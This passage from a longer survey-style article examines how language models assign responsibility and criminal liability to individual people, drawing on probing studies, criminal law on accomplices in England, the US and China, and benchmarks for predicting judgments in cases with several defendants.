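Yu and colleagues tested whether five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters internally represent the five dimensions. They trained probes on the residual stream just before the model answers. For the invented scenarios, they tested each probe on a type of event absent from its training data, such as a traffic accident or a drowning, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar story.

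The probes were most accurate for intention and obligation, at close to 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models, compared with 50% for guessing. They were less accurate for foreknowledge, particularly in the two smallest models. Much of the information was present before the model began to reason. Average accuracy was 73.8% at the last token of the prompt and 71.1% just before the answer.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also steered the models. They added or subtracted a small amount of a dimension's direction in the residual stream and checked whether the verdict became harsher or milder as expected. They compared the result with the unedited model, with steering in a random direction, and with steering in a direction learned from scrambled labels. A dimension passed only if the verdict shifted as expected in clearly more than half of the questions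 in all three comparisons.

Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at about 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. At 60%, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, dimension and question passed, compared with 6 at 20% and 9 in the final layer. Foreknowledge affected both responsibility and blame verdicts in the Llama models, but only responsibility verdicts in the Qwen models. Controllability had the fewest effects.

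The experiment supports the view that these models use something like intention and obligation when they assign blame. It is weaker evidence that they use the intention and obligation of the person being judged. Obligation often follows from a role, so a probe for it might instead detect that the question is about a supervisor or a parent. Steering changes the verdict on whoever the question names, and it would do so even if the model had mistakenly given that person someone else's intention. Ben and Cole differ in foreknowledge but not in intention, and the results for foreknowledge were less consistent.

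As a control, the researchers trained a classifier on the scenario text alone, which is the same whichever person the question is about. In the three larger models, the probes beat this classifier in most layers, so the models had probably computed something about the particular person. A more direct check would be to change only the name in the question and see whether the probe's reading changed to match, as Ravulapalli and colleagues did with their paired words.

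### Lifting a box together

A model can also keep each person's facts separate but assign responsibility by a different rule than people use. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues studied this in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025), using a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength, the most force they can produce, and an effort, the share of that strength they use. Each contestant's force is their strength multiplied by their effort, and the two succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

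Suppose two contestants try to lift a box that weighs 10 units. One has a strength of 10 and uses 30% of it, and the other has a strength of 3 and uses all of it. Each produces a force of 3, so they fail. Someone who judges by force would blame them equally. Someone who judges by effort would blame the stronger one. So would someone who considers what each could have done, because they would have lifted the box if the stronger contestant had used 70% of their strength, and the weaker one could not have done more.

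The researchers gave 55 such scenarios to GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and asked how much credit or blame each contestant deserved, from 0 to 10. They compared the answers with seven cognitive models, which are formulas from psychology. Three use the contestant's force, strength or effort. Three use the chance that the contestant, the partner or either of them could have changed the result by trying harder or less hard. The last averages the effort formula with the one that considers both contestants' chances. The formulas have no adjustable parameters, so the researchers could measure how well they correlated with the answers without fitting them first.

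| Whose answers | Best formula | Correlation after a failure | Correlation after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Force | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Force | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Force | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| People | Average of effort and what both could have done | 0.92 | 0.90 |

People and language models seem to use different rules, even though their answers can be similar. GPT-4's answers correlated with people's at 0.90 when the contestants succeeded, but at 0.46 when they failed. A benchmark that contained only successes would not have shown most of the difference.

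*Actual or counterfactual?*, a follow-up by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, tested ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The force formula best matched seven of them, including all four Llama models. Larger models generally agreed more with people about failures, but force was still the better explanation for most of these larger models. The researchers suggest that language models may be worse at working out how a failure could have been a success, or may not treat that question as relevant to blame. All ten models date from early 2025 or before.

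These studies give some evidence about mix-ups, though they were not designed to find them. The prompts stated both contestants' numbers, and the models judged one contestant at a time. Half the prompts reversed the order. If GPT-4 had regularly swapped the contestants' numbers, the one who produced less force would have received more credit, and its answers could not have correlated so well with the force formula. GPT-4o-mini's answers about failures are harder to explain. When two equally strong contestants failed, it gave them about the same blame even if one had tried much harder. It may have treated the failure as belonging to the whole team, which would resemble a spillover, or it may have tracked who had done less and still assigned equal blame.

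## What criminal law requires for each participant

A criminal court can convict someone only if it finds that they committed a particular offence, however much they deserve blame. Most offences require both an act and a mental element, or mens rea. In England, theft means dishonestly taking someone else's property with the intention of keeping it from them permanently. Ana did that, but Ben and Cole took nothing. If people were liable only for their own physical acts, neither man could be guilty of theft.

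The law can, however, hold one person responsible for another's act, depending on what the first person knew and intended. A model makes a legal mistake if it treats Cole as not guilty because he never touched the money, or Ben as guilty because he belonged to the group.

### Principals, accessories, conspirators and innocent agents

A principal carries out a crime, as Ana did, and an accessory helps or encourages the principal. In *R v Jogee*, a judgment of the UK Supreme Court, Hughes and Toulson (2016) explained that an accessory is guilty of the same offence as the principal. Someone who keeps watch outside a bank, or who supplies the shotgun and stays at home, is as guilty of the robbery as the person who goes in with the gun.

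Conspirators agree with each other to commit a crime. The agreement is itself an offence, even if nobody carries out the plan. Cole would be a conspirator if he and Ana had agreed on the theft beforehand.

An innocent agent carries out the criminal act without knowing it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an old English case in which a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, and his wife was not guilty. Ben is close to being an innocent agent, but Ana took the money herself. If she had told him the cash in the till was hers and asked him to fetch it, she would have committed the theft even though he took the money.

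Sometimes nobody can prove which defendant was the principal. Hughes and Toulson noted that a court can still convict a defendant if the prosecution proves that he took part as either a principal or an accessory. A model could therefore confuse the man who stabbed the victim with the man who urged him on and still give the right verdict on both.

### Foresight and intention in *R v Jogee*

Under English law, an accessory must have helped or encouraged the crime and intended to do so. They must therefore have known the facts that made the principal's conduct criminal. In a 1950 case, a builder sold a house for £250 more than the law allowed, and magistrates convicted his solicitors of helping him. A higher court quashed the convictions of two partners in the firm who hadn't known about the extra payment. Like Ben, they gave real help with something they believed was lawful.

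An accessory does not need to know every detail of the crime. In another case, a member of a paramilitary group guided a car to a country inn, knowing the men in it planned a violent attack. He did not know they would use a bomb, but it was enough that he knew the kind of crime and meant to help.

It is harder to decide what an accomplice is guilty of when the principal goes further than planned. In 2011 Jogee and a friend, Hirsi, went late at night to a house in Leicester. Hirsi stabbed a man with a kitchen knife while Jogee, who had a bottle, shouted encouragement. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he encouraged Hirsi and realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm. English courts had applied this rule for about thirty years.

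The Supreme Court decided that this rule was a mistake. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, so the old rule required less of the accessory, who only had to foresee the stabbing, than of the person who did it. In its press summary, the UK Supreme Court (2016) called foresight "simply evidence (albeit sometimes strong evidence)" of an intention to help. A jury may infer that intention from what the accessory foresaw, but it doesn't have to.

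Intention in this sense can be conditional. Bank robbers who bring guns may hope never to fire them but still intend to shoot if anyone resists. Hughes and Toulson thought a jury could have found the intention required for murder in Jogee's case, and that he was guilty of at least manslaughter. At a retrial later in 2016, a jury convicted him of manslaughter.

In a Jamaican appeal the judges heard alongside Jogee's, a man called Ruddock had, according to police, admitted tying up a taxi driver during a robbery but said someone else cut the driver's throat. The trial judge should have told the jury that taking part in the robbery did not automatically make Ruddock a party to the murder. Two people involved in the same act can also be guilty of different crimes. If one man encourages another to borrow a bicycle without permission, and the second man decides to keep it, the second is guilty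 of theft and the first only of a lesser offence.

### When an accomplice learns about the gun

Writing for the US Supreme Court in *Rosemond v. United States*, Kagan (2014) considered the timing of an accomplice's knowledge. Rosemond and two others drove to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and one of the two men in the group fired at him. Witnesses disagreed about which man fired. The prosecution argued that Rosemond had either fired the gun himself or helped the man who did.

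Rosemond was charged with using a gun during a drug crime, an offense with two parts. According to Kagan, an accomplice only has to help with one part, so helping with the drug sale was enough. But the accomplice must intend the whole crime. To be guilty, Rosemond therefore had to know that someone would be armed while he still had a realistic chance to walk away.

The trial judge had asked the jury only whether Rosemond knew about the gun, not when he found out. The prosecutor had told the jury that nobody could be present at a drug deal when shots were fired and not know about the gun. Anyone present would have known once the shooting started, but Rosemond might not have known when he joined the deal. A model that read the case from start to finish could make the same mistake and assume that a person already knew something he learned only later.

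Rosemond's lawyers gave the example of a driver who spends the whole journey trying to persuade a robber to leave his gun behind. Kagan thought this driver would still be guilty of helping with an armed robbery if he went ahead knowing that the gun was coming, because an accomplice doesn't have to want the gun there. *Jogee* is compatible with this, since it concerns a man who realised that something might happen, whereas the driver knows that the plan includes a gun.

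### Ben and Cole in court

Under English law, the robbery story leads to these results:

| Question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Is Ben an accessory to theft? | No, he thought Ana was collecting a debt | Yes |
| Is Cole an accessory to theft? | Yes | No, he thought the shop owed her the money |
| Is Ben an accessory to the wounding? | No | No, unless he meant to help her use force if necessary |
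| Is Cole an accessory to the wounding? | No, unless he meant to help her use force if necessary | No |

An English case from 1960 supports the answers about the wound. Two men broke into a post office while a third waited outside, and the burglars knocked down the owner. The trial judge told the jury that anyone who had joined the burglary was liable for any violence during it. The appeal court quashed the conviction of one of the three because the jury should have asked whether he shared an intention to use violence. Not knowing about the knife helps the man who knew about the theft, but it doesn't settle whether he shared such an intention, because he might have expected Ana to use her fists.

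US federal law could go further and hold Cole liable for the stabbing if he had also agreed with Ana to steal. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a conspirator is liable for crimes that the others commit to further the plan, if those crimes were reasonably foreseeable. Lawyers could disagree about whether a stabbing was foreseeable in a theft from an open till. A model that convicts Cole of the wounding on this ground may therefore be applying a harsh rule to the right facts, without confusing his knowledge with Ana's.

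Because of the timing rule in *Rosemond*, a model has to keep track of when Cole learned about the knife as well as whether he did. If he first sees it when Ana walks in, the question is whether he could still have shut the till or raised the alarm.

### Guilt for a killing and the death penalty

Some US states hold people responsible for killings they neither committed nor intended. Under the felony-murder rule, a death during a robbery can make every participant guilty of murder. The prosecution still has to prove that each of them meant to take part in the robbery, but not that they meant anyone to die.

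The US Supreme Court's *Enmund v. Florida* (1982) limits the punishment a state can impose under this rule. Earl Enmund was probably in a car about 200 yards away while two accomplices robbed an elderly couple, the Kerseys, at their farmhouse. The couple died in the shooting that followed. Florida convicted Enmund of murder and sentenced him to death. The Supreme Court overturned the death sentence because the state had "attributed to Enmund the culpability of those who killed the Kerseys". That is almost exactly what a spillover error is, although here it came from a deliberate legal rule rather than confusion about the facts.

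The judges also considered how likely a robbery was to end in a killing. Only about one in 200 did, so joining a robbery was not the same as accepting that someone would die. They also cited a 1966 study of 111 capital convictions, in which judges and juries disagreed about the felony-murder rule only over the death penalty. The jurors seem to have been willing to convict every participant of murder but resisted giving them all the same punishment.

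Five years later, in *Tison v. Arizona* (1987), the US Supreme Court dealt with two brothers who were much more involved. Ricky and Raymond Tison had brought guns into a prison and armed their father and another convicted murderer. After the escape, the brothers helped stop and rob a family of four, and the two older men then shot the family. The brothers said the shooting had surprised them.

Arizona's highest court found that the brothers had intended to kill because they could have anticipated the use of lethal force. The US Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, since almost anyone who joins an armed robbery can anticipate bloodshed. But it held that a death sentence was possible for someone who played a major part in the crime and showed reckless indifference to human life. It sent the case back to Arizona to decide whether the brothers had shown such indifference. A model that predicts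 sentences after such a killing would have to assess each defendant's part in the crime and attitude to the danger separately, even if all of them were guilty of murder.

### Joint crime in China

The main datasets for predicting judgments come from Chinese courts, which divide participants differently. Article 25 of China's criminal law defines a joint crime as an intentional crime that two or more people commit together. Article 26, translated in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), defines a principal, and Articles 27 to 29 set the rules for other participants.

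| Role | Who has it | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Organises or leads a criminal group, or plays a principal part in a joint crime | For a group's ringleader, based on all the group's crimes; for others, on the crimes they took part in, organised or directed |
| Accomplice | Plays a secondary or supporting part | Lighter, reduced below the normal range, or none |
| Coerced participant | Takes part under coercion | Reduced or none |
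| Abettor | Incites someone else to commit the crime | According to the part they played |

English law distinguishes the person who carries out a crime from the person who helps, while Chinese law mainly classifies participants by how important their parts were. A gang leader who plans a robbery and stays at home is an accessory in England and a principal in China. If a model trained mostly on English texts called that leader an accessory in a Chinese case, it might have correctly identified who did what but applied the English label.

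In the first version of the story, Cole would probably be an accomplice, although a court might consider the open till important enough to make him a principal. If Ana had threatened him, he could be a coerced participant. Ben would have no part in the joint crime because he didn't share the intention to steal. Under the rule on ringleaders, attributing a whole group's crimes to one person can be correct, but doing so to an ordinary member would be a spillover error.

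Chinese lawyers traditionally check four elements before they find a crime, and some datasets label them. In the first version, the elements of the theft are as follows:

| Element | Meaning | The theft |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The interest that the crime harms | The shop's property |
| Objective element | The act, its result and the link between them | Ana took the money, Ben drove her and Cole left the till open |
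| Subject | Who can commit the crime, including age, mental capacity and sometimes position | All three, if they are adults of sound mind |
| Subjective element | Intention or negligence, and sometimes purpose | Ana and Cole intended the theft; Ben did not |

The object is the same for everyone, but the other three elements have to be checked for each person. Cole's job might matter under "subject", because China has a separate offence for employees who use their position to take their employer's property. A dataset or model that recorded only one subjective element for the whole case, such as "intent to steal", would wrongly attribute that intent to Ben.

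### How well people keep defendants apart

American judges have long worried that jurors will let one defendant's guilt count against another. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), Simon Brown had arranged fraudulent loan applications for at least eight separate groups of people. Prosecutors charged everyone with a single conspiracy, although most of the groups were connected only through Brown. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions before it, warned of the "transference of guilt from one to another", and insisted that guilt remains individual even in a conspiracy.

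In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), two men were tried together for armed robbery. One of them, Evans, had confessed that he and Bruton did it, but he didn't testify, so Bruton's lawyer could not question him. The judge told the jury to use the confession only against Evans. The Supreme Court overturned Bruton's conviction because jurors could not be trusted to ignore the confession when they considered his guilt. In *Samia v. United States* (2023), the court allowed a confession that called the defendant "the other person" instead of naming him, as long as the judge told the jury not to use it against the defendant, although jurors in such a trial may well guess who the other person is.

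Most of the experimental evidence concerns several charges against one defendant. In 1985 the psychologists Edith Greene and Elizabeth Loftus had mock jurors read about a murder charge, a rape charge, or both against the same man. People who judged the charges together were more likely to convict. Other researchers proposed that jurors in joined trials confuse the evidence for different charges, let weak evidence add up, or conclude that the defendant is a criminal type. Only the first resembles confusing one person with another, and in these experiments the confusion is between crimes.

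A larger Australian study found less confusion. In 2016 Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues showed videos of child abuse trials to 1,029 people, who deliberated in 90 mock juries. Juries convicted more often when several complainants testified against the defendant, but the researchers found little sign that jurors had mixed up the evidence. The researchers thought the accounts had legitimately supported each other.

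In 2006, Andrew Leipold and Hossein Abbasi analysed nearly 20,000 US federal trials, including trials of several defendants together. Defendants who faced several charges were about 10% more likely to be convicted of the most serious one than those who faced a single charge, but having a co-defendant made almost no difference. This is some evidence that one defendant's apparent guilt doesn't make a co-defendant's conviction more likely. But prosecutors and judges decide who is tried together, so joint trials may differ from separate ones in other ways, and harm to some defendants could cancel out benefits to others in the average.

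None of these studies measures how often people assign an act or a role to the wrong defendant. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) come a little closer in *JudgmentLens*. They built an AI reading tool that groups each ruling with the defendant it applies to, because readers can otherwise confuse which sentence or finding applies to which defendant. Sixteen people without legal training read two Chinese joint-theft judgments of about 14 pages each, one as a PDF and the other with the tool.

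Readers rated how well each format helped them tell principals from accessories, giving the PDF an average of 3.44 out of 7 and the tool 5.31. They also finished about four minutes faster with the tool. But their scores on a comprehension test did not differ reliably, averaging 7.75 out of 10 with the PDF and 8.81 with the tool. Readers evidently felt clearer about the roles with the tool, but this doesn't show that they identified the roles more accurately.

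The test covered much more than roles, and some of its questions could not show whether a reader had confused the defendants. In one judgment, both defendants received a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 yuan, so a reader who swapped them would still get full marks for their sentences. The other judgment had three defendants with different prison terms, and readers earned the point only if they got all three right. In a later task, the same people used a PDF and the chatbot DeepSeek and were asked why one thief counted as an accomplice. The answer was that he had kept watch outside, but the main results don't include how many readers got it right.

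## Predicting judgments for several defendants

Legal judgment prediction means predicting the charges, the applicable law and the sentence from a description of the facts. When a case has several defendants, a model has to do this for each of them. Some datasets record what the court decided about every defendant, so they come closest to a large test of whether models assign guilt to the right person.

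In the usual set-up, the model receives one defendant's name followed by the facts of the whole case. To get a prediction for a co-defendant, researchers change only the name. A model that ignores the name will therefore predict the same charge and sentence for every defendant.

### Why early datasets had one defendant per case

CAIL2018, the standard Chinese dataset for this task, contains about 2.7 million criminal cases, each with a single defendant. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *CMDL*, explain that researchers left out cases with several defendants because those cases are more complex. Court documents usually present the facts chronologically, so one person's acts are scattered among everybody else's. Extracting only the sentences that name a given defendant produces disjointed fragments.

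In their example, Wang helps to break the lock of a house, Liu and Xu go in and steal jewellery and electronics, and two days later Xu turns himself in. Wang gets six months' detention for illegal intrusion. Liu and Xu are both guilty of theft, but Liu gets two years in prison and Xu only one. A model that attributed Xu's surrender to Liu would predict the right charges for all three but swap Liu's and Xu's sentences.

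Excluding cases with more than one defendant leaves out at least 30% of cases, according to an estimate cited by Lyu, Hao and colleagues (2023) in *Multi-Defendant Legal Judgment Prediction via Hierarchical Reasoning*. They built a dataset of such cases, MultiLJP, in which eight people who had passed China's legal qualification exam labelled the outcome for each defendant. Huang and colleagues built a much larger one, CMDL, with a program that extracts the outcomes from the text of the judgments.

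Two other datasets have a narrower purpose. *Through the MUD* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduced MUD, for which doctoral students in law also marked the sentences that describe each defendant's act, its result and the defendant's state of mind. These categories follow the four elements of a crime in Chinese law. *MultiJustice* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) introduced MPMCP, which has equal numbers of cases for each combination of one or several defendants with one or several charges. All four datasets draw on China Judgments Online, a government website.

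| Dataset | Cases | Defendants per case | Different charges | Cases in which defendants' charges differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiLJP | 23,717 | 3.4 on average | 23 | 26.8% |
| CMDL | 393,945 | 3.0 on average | 321 | 4.9% |
| MUD | 2,856 | 2.5 on average | 22 | 31% |
| MPMCP | 20,000 | One in half the cases, several in the rest | 306 | Not reported |

### Same charge, different sentence

In MultiLJP, the outcome differs between defendants in 89.58% of cases, mostly because of sentencing. Defendants received different sentences in 88.54% of cases, different charges in 26.80%, and were judged under different articles of the law in 18.91%. CMDL shows the same pattern more strongly. In 69% of its cases, the defendants had the same charges but different sentences, and in only 4.9% did their charges differ. CMDL's figures are probably closer to what is normal in Chinese courts, because it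 covers far more kinds of crime and includes more than half of the nearly 700,000 documents collected for it.

Because of these proportions, a model can score high without telling defendants apart. On CMDL, a model that always found a correct charge for the case but ignored names and gave that charge to every defendant would be right about roughly 95% of defendants. The best model that Huang and colleagues tested predicted the charges correctly for about 82%, so most of its errors probably came from misidentifying the group's crime. On MultiLJP, the hypothetical model would be right about every defendant in 73% of cases. If it was also right about half the defendants in the remaining cases, its accuracy would be about 87%, higher than all but one of the real models in that study.

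Low accuracy in predicting sentences is weak evidence that a model mixes up defendants, even though co-defendants' sentences usually do differ. The best model on CMDL predicted only about 29% of sentences correctly, but a sentence also depends on a judge's discretion, and models find it just as hard to predict when a defendant is tried alone. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on both CAIL2018 and CMDL. The best of them predicted the prison term correctly for 22.1% of defendants tried alone and 25.6% of those with co-defendants.

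The useful cases are the few in which the defendants' charges differ. Huang and colleagues extracted 50 cases of each type and found that most of the pre-trained models predicted charges worst when each defendant had a single charge and those charges differed. The exception was the model with the best overall results.

### One charge for the whole case

Wei and colleagues divided MUD into an easy set, where all defendants in a case have the same charge, and a hard set, where at least two have different charges. They reported both the share of defendants whose charge the model predicted correctly and the share of cases in which it predicted every defendant's charge correctly.

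RoBERTa, a 2019 language model much smaller than today's chatbots, was trained on MUD. It then predicted the correct judgment for 82.0% of defendants in the easy set, with an all-correct rate of 81.2%. In the hard set, it was correct for 74.0% of defendants, but its all-correct rate was only 51.4%.

To interpret these pairs, it helps to compare them with what independent errors would give. If a is the accuracy per defendant and sₙ is the share of cases with n defendants, the all-correct rate would be

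s₂a² + s₃a³ + s₄a⁴

In the easy set, 68.8% of cases have two defendants, 21.9% have three and 9.3% have four. In the hard set, the shares are 47.8%, 34.8% and 17.4%.

| Set | Accuracy per defendant | All-correct rate with independent errors | Actual all-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: same charge | 82.0% | 62.5% | 81.2% |
| Hard: different charges | 74.0% | 45.5% | 51.4% |

In the easy set, the actual rate is almost 19 points higher than it would be if errors were independent. RoBERTa nearly always got either every defendant in a case right or every defendant wrong, as it would if it chose a single charge for the case and gave it to all of them. The other models in the study also had nearly equal pairs of scores. Lawformer, a model trained on long Chinese legal documents, scored 84.5% and 83.8%, and LegalBERT scored 80.1% and 79.8%.

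If two men commit the same fraud together, a model that considers each of them separately may still confuse fraud with contract fraud both times, because the two offences are equally hard to tell apart in each man's case. Results on the easy set therefore can't show whether the model considered each man separately or took a shortcut.

RoBERTa's results on the hard set show that it didn't always rely on the shortcut. A model that always gave everyone in a case the same charge would have an all-correct rate of zero there and could be right about at most 63% of defendants. RoBERTa exceeded both figures. Still, its all-correct rate fell by 30 points between the two sets, while its accuracy per defendant fell by only 8. Part of the drop in the all-correct rate comes from hard cases having slightly more defendants, each of whom is another chance to make a mistake, rather than from mixing people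 up.

The same figures give a rough idea of the kind of mistake RoBERTa made. If the test cases have the same mix of sizes as the whole hard set, it misjudged an average of 0.70 defendants per case. It made all of those errors in the 48.6% of cases it didn't get completely right, so it misjudged an average of 1.44 defendants per failed case. Since every failed case has at least one error, at least 56% of them must have exactly one. A full swap produces two errors, so at most 44% of the failures can be full swaps. This fits the earlier prediction that one-sided errors should be more common, although some of the misjudged defendants may have received a charge that belonged to nobody in the case.

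### Wang, Jiang and Zhu

One case from MUD shows a swap and a spillover in the answers of two different models. In Zibo, Zhu quarrelled with a man called Xing over a taxi. Zhu contacted Jiang, who arrived with Wang, bringing sticks and a dagger. They fought Zhang and Zhai, two men Xing had gathered. Wang stabbed Zhai in the abdomen and Zhang in the leg.

The court convicted Wang of intentional injury, and Jiang and Zhu of affray, the offence of taking part in a group fight.

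| | Wang | Jiang | Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Intentional injury | Affray | Affray |
| LegalBERT | Affray | Intentional injury | Affray |
| EJudge without its element selector | Intentional injury | Intentional injury | Affray |
| EJudge | Intentional injury | Affray | Affray |

LegalBERT swapped Wang's and Jiang's charges. EJudge, a model that Wei and colleagues designed for MUD, also assigned Wang's charge to Jiang when they switched off one of its parts. Both models predicted the right two charges for the case, so a grader who compared only the list of charges would have accepted both answers.

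Jiang is also the person most likely to be confused with Wang. The text introduces the two men together, in a clause about arriving with weapons, and only a later sentence identifies who used the dagger. Zhu, who started the quarrel, appears in a different part of the story, and neither model gave him the wrong charge. But Wei and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model's strengths, so it can't show how common either error is.

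### Working out each defendant's part first

The two teams that labelled their cases by hand also built models that look for each person's role before choosing a charge. Lyu and colleagues called theirs the Hierarchical Reasoning Network, or HRN. It uses mT5, a multilingual model from Google, and works in four steps:

1. From the facts and the names of all the defendants, it predicts who helped whom.
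2. For one defendant, it uses that result to predict the circumstances that affect the sentence, such as a confession, a previous conviction or a minor role.
3. It uses both results to predict the law articles, then the charges, then the sentence.
4. It predicts the same three things in reverse order and keeps whichever version it is more confident about.

The first step is the only one in which the model considers all the defendants together. Lyu and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to see how much each contributed. The figures are shares of defendants for whom the prediction was right:

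| Version | Law articles | Charges | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HRN | 91.5% | 89.5% | 42.7% |
| Without who helped whom | 89.1% | 86.8% | 37.8% |
| Without sentencing circumstances | 88.6% | 86.0% | 32.7% |
| Without the forward order | 89.1% | 86.0% | 35.8% |
| Without the reverse order | 90.9% | 83.5% | 37.4% |
| mT5 with none of these steps | 87.5% | 81.5% | 33.7% |
| HRN with human labels for roles and circumstances | 92.3% | 90.6% | 44.4% |

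Lyu and colleagues conclude that knowing who helped whom matters especially for predicting charges, and that the circumstances matter especially for predicting sentences. The claim about sentences is well supported, since accuracy fell by ten points without the circumstances. The claim about charges is less clearly supported, because removing the circumstances hurt charge prediction slightly more than removing the relationships did. Removing the reverse order hurt it most, and that order has no direct connection with telling people apart.

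The last row is the most informative about mix-ups. When the researchers supplied the correct roles and circumstances, accuracy on charges rose by only about one point and accuracy on sentences by less than two. Most of HRN's remaining errors must therefore come from something else in the facts or from how the model gets from a role to a verdict, rather than from mistakes about who helped whom or who confessed.

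In one MultiLJP case, defendant A argued with someone at an entertainment venue, recruited B, and followed the victim to the entrance, where B beat the victim up. The court convicted both of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a Chinese public-order offence, and sentenced A to fifteen months and B to eleven. MAMD, an earlier model for cases with several defendants, predicted the right charge for B but theft for A. HRN identified B as A's helper and got both outcomes right. Nobody in the case stole anything, so MAMD's error did not come from confusing one defendant's acts with the other's. The same charge was correct for both men, although only B hit the victim, because both were legally liable for the attack.

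Huang and colleagues could not test HRN on CMDL because HRN needs human labels for roles during training, and CMDL doesn't have them. *Legal Judgment Prediction Based on Chain of Judgment* (2025), by some of the MultiLJP team, adds a step that compares the correct chain of predictions with ones that are easy to confuse with it. They report a clear improvement over earlier methods.

EJudge's element selector takes the facts and one defendant's name, and picks out the sentences that describe that person's act, its result and their state of mind. A second component uses these sentences to predict the broad category of crime, such as offences against property. A third compares the same sentences with the legal definition of each charge. EJudge multiplies the scores from the second and third components and chooses the charge with the highest result.

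If mix-ups come from reading sentences about the wrong person, the element selector should help most in the hard set. Wei and colleagues report that removing it lowered accuracy there from 74.5% to 70.4% per defendant, and the all-correct rate from 54.0% to 50.8%. Removing any other component lowered accuracy less. However, these figures may be wrong, because eight of the ten scores for EJudge without its selector are identical to those of RoBERTa with automatically selected sentences. The two that differ are the hard-set accuracies, where RoBERTa scored 74.8% and 54.8%. If the researchers copied the row and these two are misprints, the selector made no difference to accuracy in hard cases.

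Other comparisons in the same study don't depend on that row. RoBERTa's all-correct rate in the hard set was 51.4% with the facts alone, 54.8% with the automatically selected sentences added and 56.6% with the sentences marked by the law students added. EJudge reached 59.8% with the students' sentences. Selecting the right sentences helps, but even with the students' selections, both models made a mistake in more than 40% of the hard cases. One reason may be that a single sentence often covers several people. For example, the sentence that EJudge selected for Jiang's act describes Jiang and Wang arriving together with weapons.

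EJudge outperformed RoBERTa mainly on rare charges. In the hard set, EJudge scored 74.0 and RoBERTa scored 64.6 on a measure that gives every charge equal weight, although the two were almost equally accurate per defendant.

### More people or more charges

A case with several defendants and several charges may be hard because of the people, the charges or both. Wang and colleagues selected 5,000 cases for each of the four combinations in MPMCP. They fine-tuned five models on 4,000 cases of each kind and tested them on 500. These are the shares of test items in which a model predicted exactly the right charges:

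| Model | One defendant, one charge | One defendant, several charges | Several defendants, one charge | Several of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5 | 75.2% | 45.4% | 68.8% | 30.0% |
| BERT | 78.6% | 44.6% | 77.8% | 29.8% |
| RoBERTa | 81.0% | 47.0% | 75.2% | 30.8% |
| Lawformer | 81.4% | 52.0% | 78.0% | 34.8% |
| InternLM2 | 84.6% | 80.2% | 81.4% | 56.2% |

InternLM2, a Chinese chatbot model from 2024, was the most recent of the five models and performed much better than the others. Its score fell from 84.6% in the simplest cases to 56.2% in the most complex.

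InternLM2's score fell 3.2 points when only defendants were added and 4.4 points when only charges were added. If these losses simply added up, it would have scored 77.0% on cases with several defendants and several charges, but it scored almost 21 points lower. Another table in the same paper gives 79.6% instead of 81.4% for several defendants with one charge, which would reduce the gap to 19 points. The other four models lost far more from added charges alone, but they also scored 9 to 14 points lower on the combination than their separate losses would predict.

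With more defendants, InternLM2's score fell by 3.2 points when there was one charge and by 24.0 points when there were several. We would expect this pattern if models had trouble assigning charges to people. A model that confuses the defendants can still answer correctly if they all share one charge, but it can make mistakes when it has to match several charges to them.

Simple spillover doesn't explain all of these errors. A model that gave a defendant the charges of everyone else in the case would name too many, but InternLM2 left out real charges even more often than it added wrong ones. With several defendants instead of one, the share of its named charges that were correct fell from 92.1% to 84.1%, while the share of a defendant's actual charges that it found fell from 91.6% to 77.7%. The other four models show the same imbalance. Swapping charges between defendants would produce both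 kinds of error, and so would losing track of a long story.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far the predicted sentences were from the real ones, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. When there was a single charge, adding defendants increased the error in all five models. Lawformer's error rose from 39.5 to 48.7, while InternLM2's rose only from 59.3 to 61.3. This is one of the few signs that co-defendants make it harder to judge a person even when everyone faces the same charge, which is plausible because each person's role can still affect the sentence.

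However, the four groups contain different cases, and the cases with several defendants and several charges have the longest descriptions. Some of the extra loss may come from length or from rarer crimes. A fairer comparison would use two versions of the same case that differ only in who did what, as in a swap pair.

### Newer models

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-130B on MUD without training them on it. Even when the prompt included similar solved cases, the best all-correct rate was 59.7%, lower than that of every model trained on the dataset. The researchers suggest that the large models could easily predict the charges for the case as a whole but failed to match them to the defendants. However, the researchers cut long descriptions to 500 tokens to save space, so the text may sometimes have ended before it reached a defendant's crime. Without this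 flaw, the result would be the clearest evidence of mix-ups in any of these studies.

Results from 2026 are mixed. All 18 methods that Yang and colleagues tested predicted charges better on CMDL than on CAIL2018. Without extra training, Qwen-Max, a large model from Alibaba, predicted the right charge for 83.3% of defendants in CMDL and 76.4% in CAIL2018. The best result on CMDL, 84.4%, came from a small Qwen model that the researchers had trained to search legal sources. Co-defendants are unlikely to make a case easier to judge, so the difference probably comes from which cases each dataset contains. Since co-defendants in CMDL rarely have different charges, a model can also do well on it without distinguishing between them.

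*JPO* (2026) reports the opposite result for models trained only on cases with one defendant. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model scored 0.812 on law articles in 1,000 new cases with several charges, but 0.701 in 800 new cases with several defendants. *JPO* attributes the drop to the model never having practiced judging defendants separately. Each training case had only one defendant, so the model did not need to learn to use the defendant's name.

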